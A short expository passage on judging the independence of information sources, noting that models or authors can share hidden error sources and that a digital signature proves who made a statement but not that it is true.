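Even honest records can miss a shared source of error. Two textbook authors may repeat a mistake they learned from an older book that neither cites, and two models from different families may have learned a mistake from the same web pages. Raja acknowledges that the independence test would pass both pairs. Comparing the sources' mistakes might reveal the connection without relying on the records, but this method needs many answers from each source.

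A record that traces two reports to the same origin also doesn't show how closely their errors are related. Bara found that this relationship determines how much the second report adds.

A digital signature prevents an impostor from using a trusted source's name, and it lets an overseer build a track record for each signer. But a company can sign a false press release, and a model can sign an inaccurate summary. If an overseer believes that 70% of a company's statements are true, proof that the company made a statement justifies only 70% confidence in that statement.
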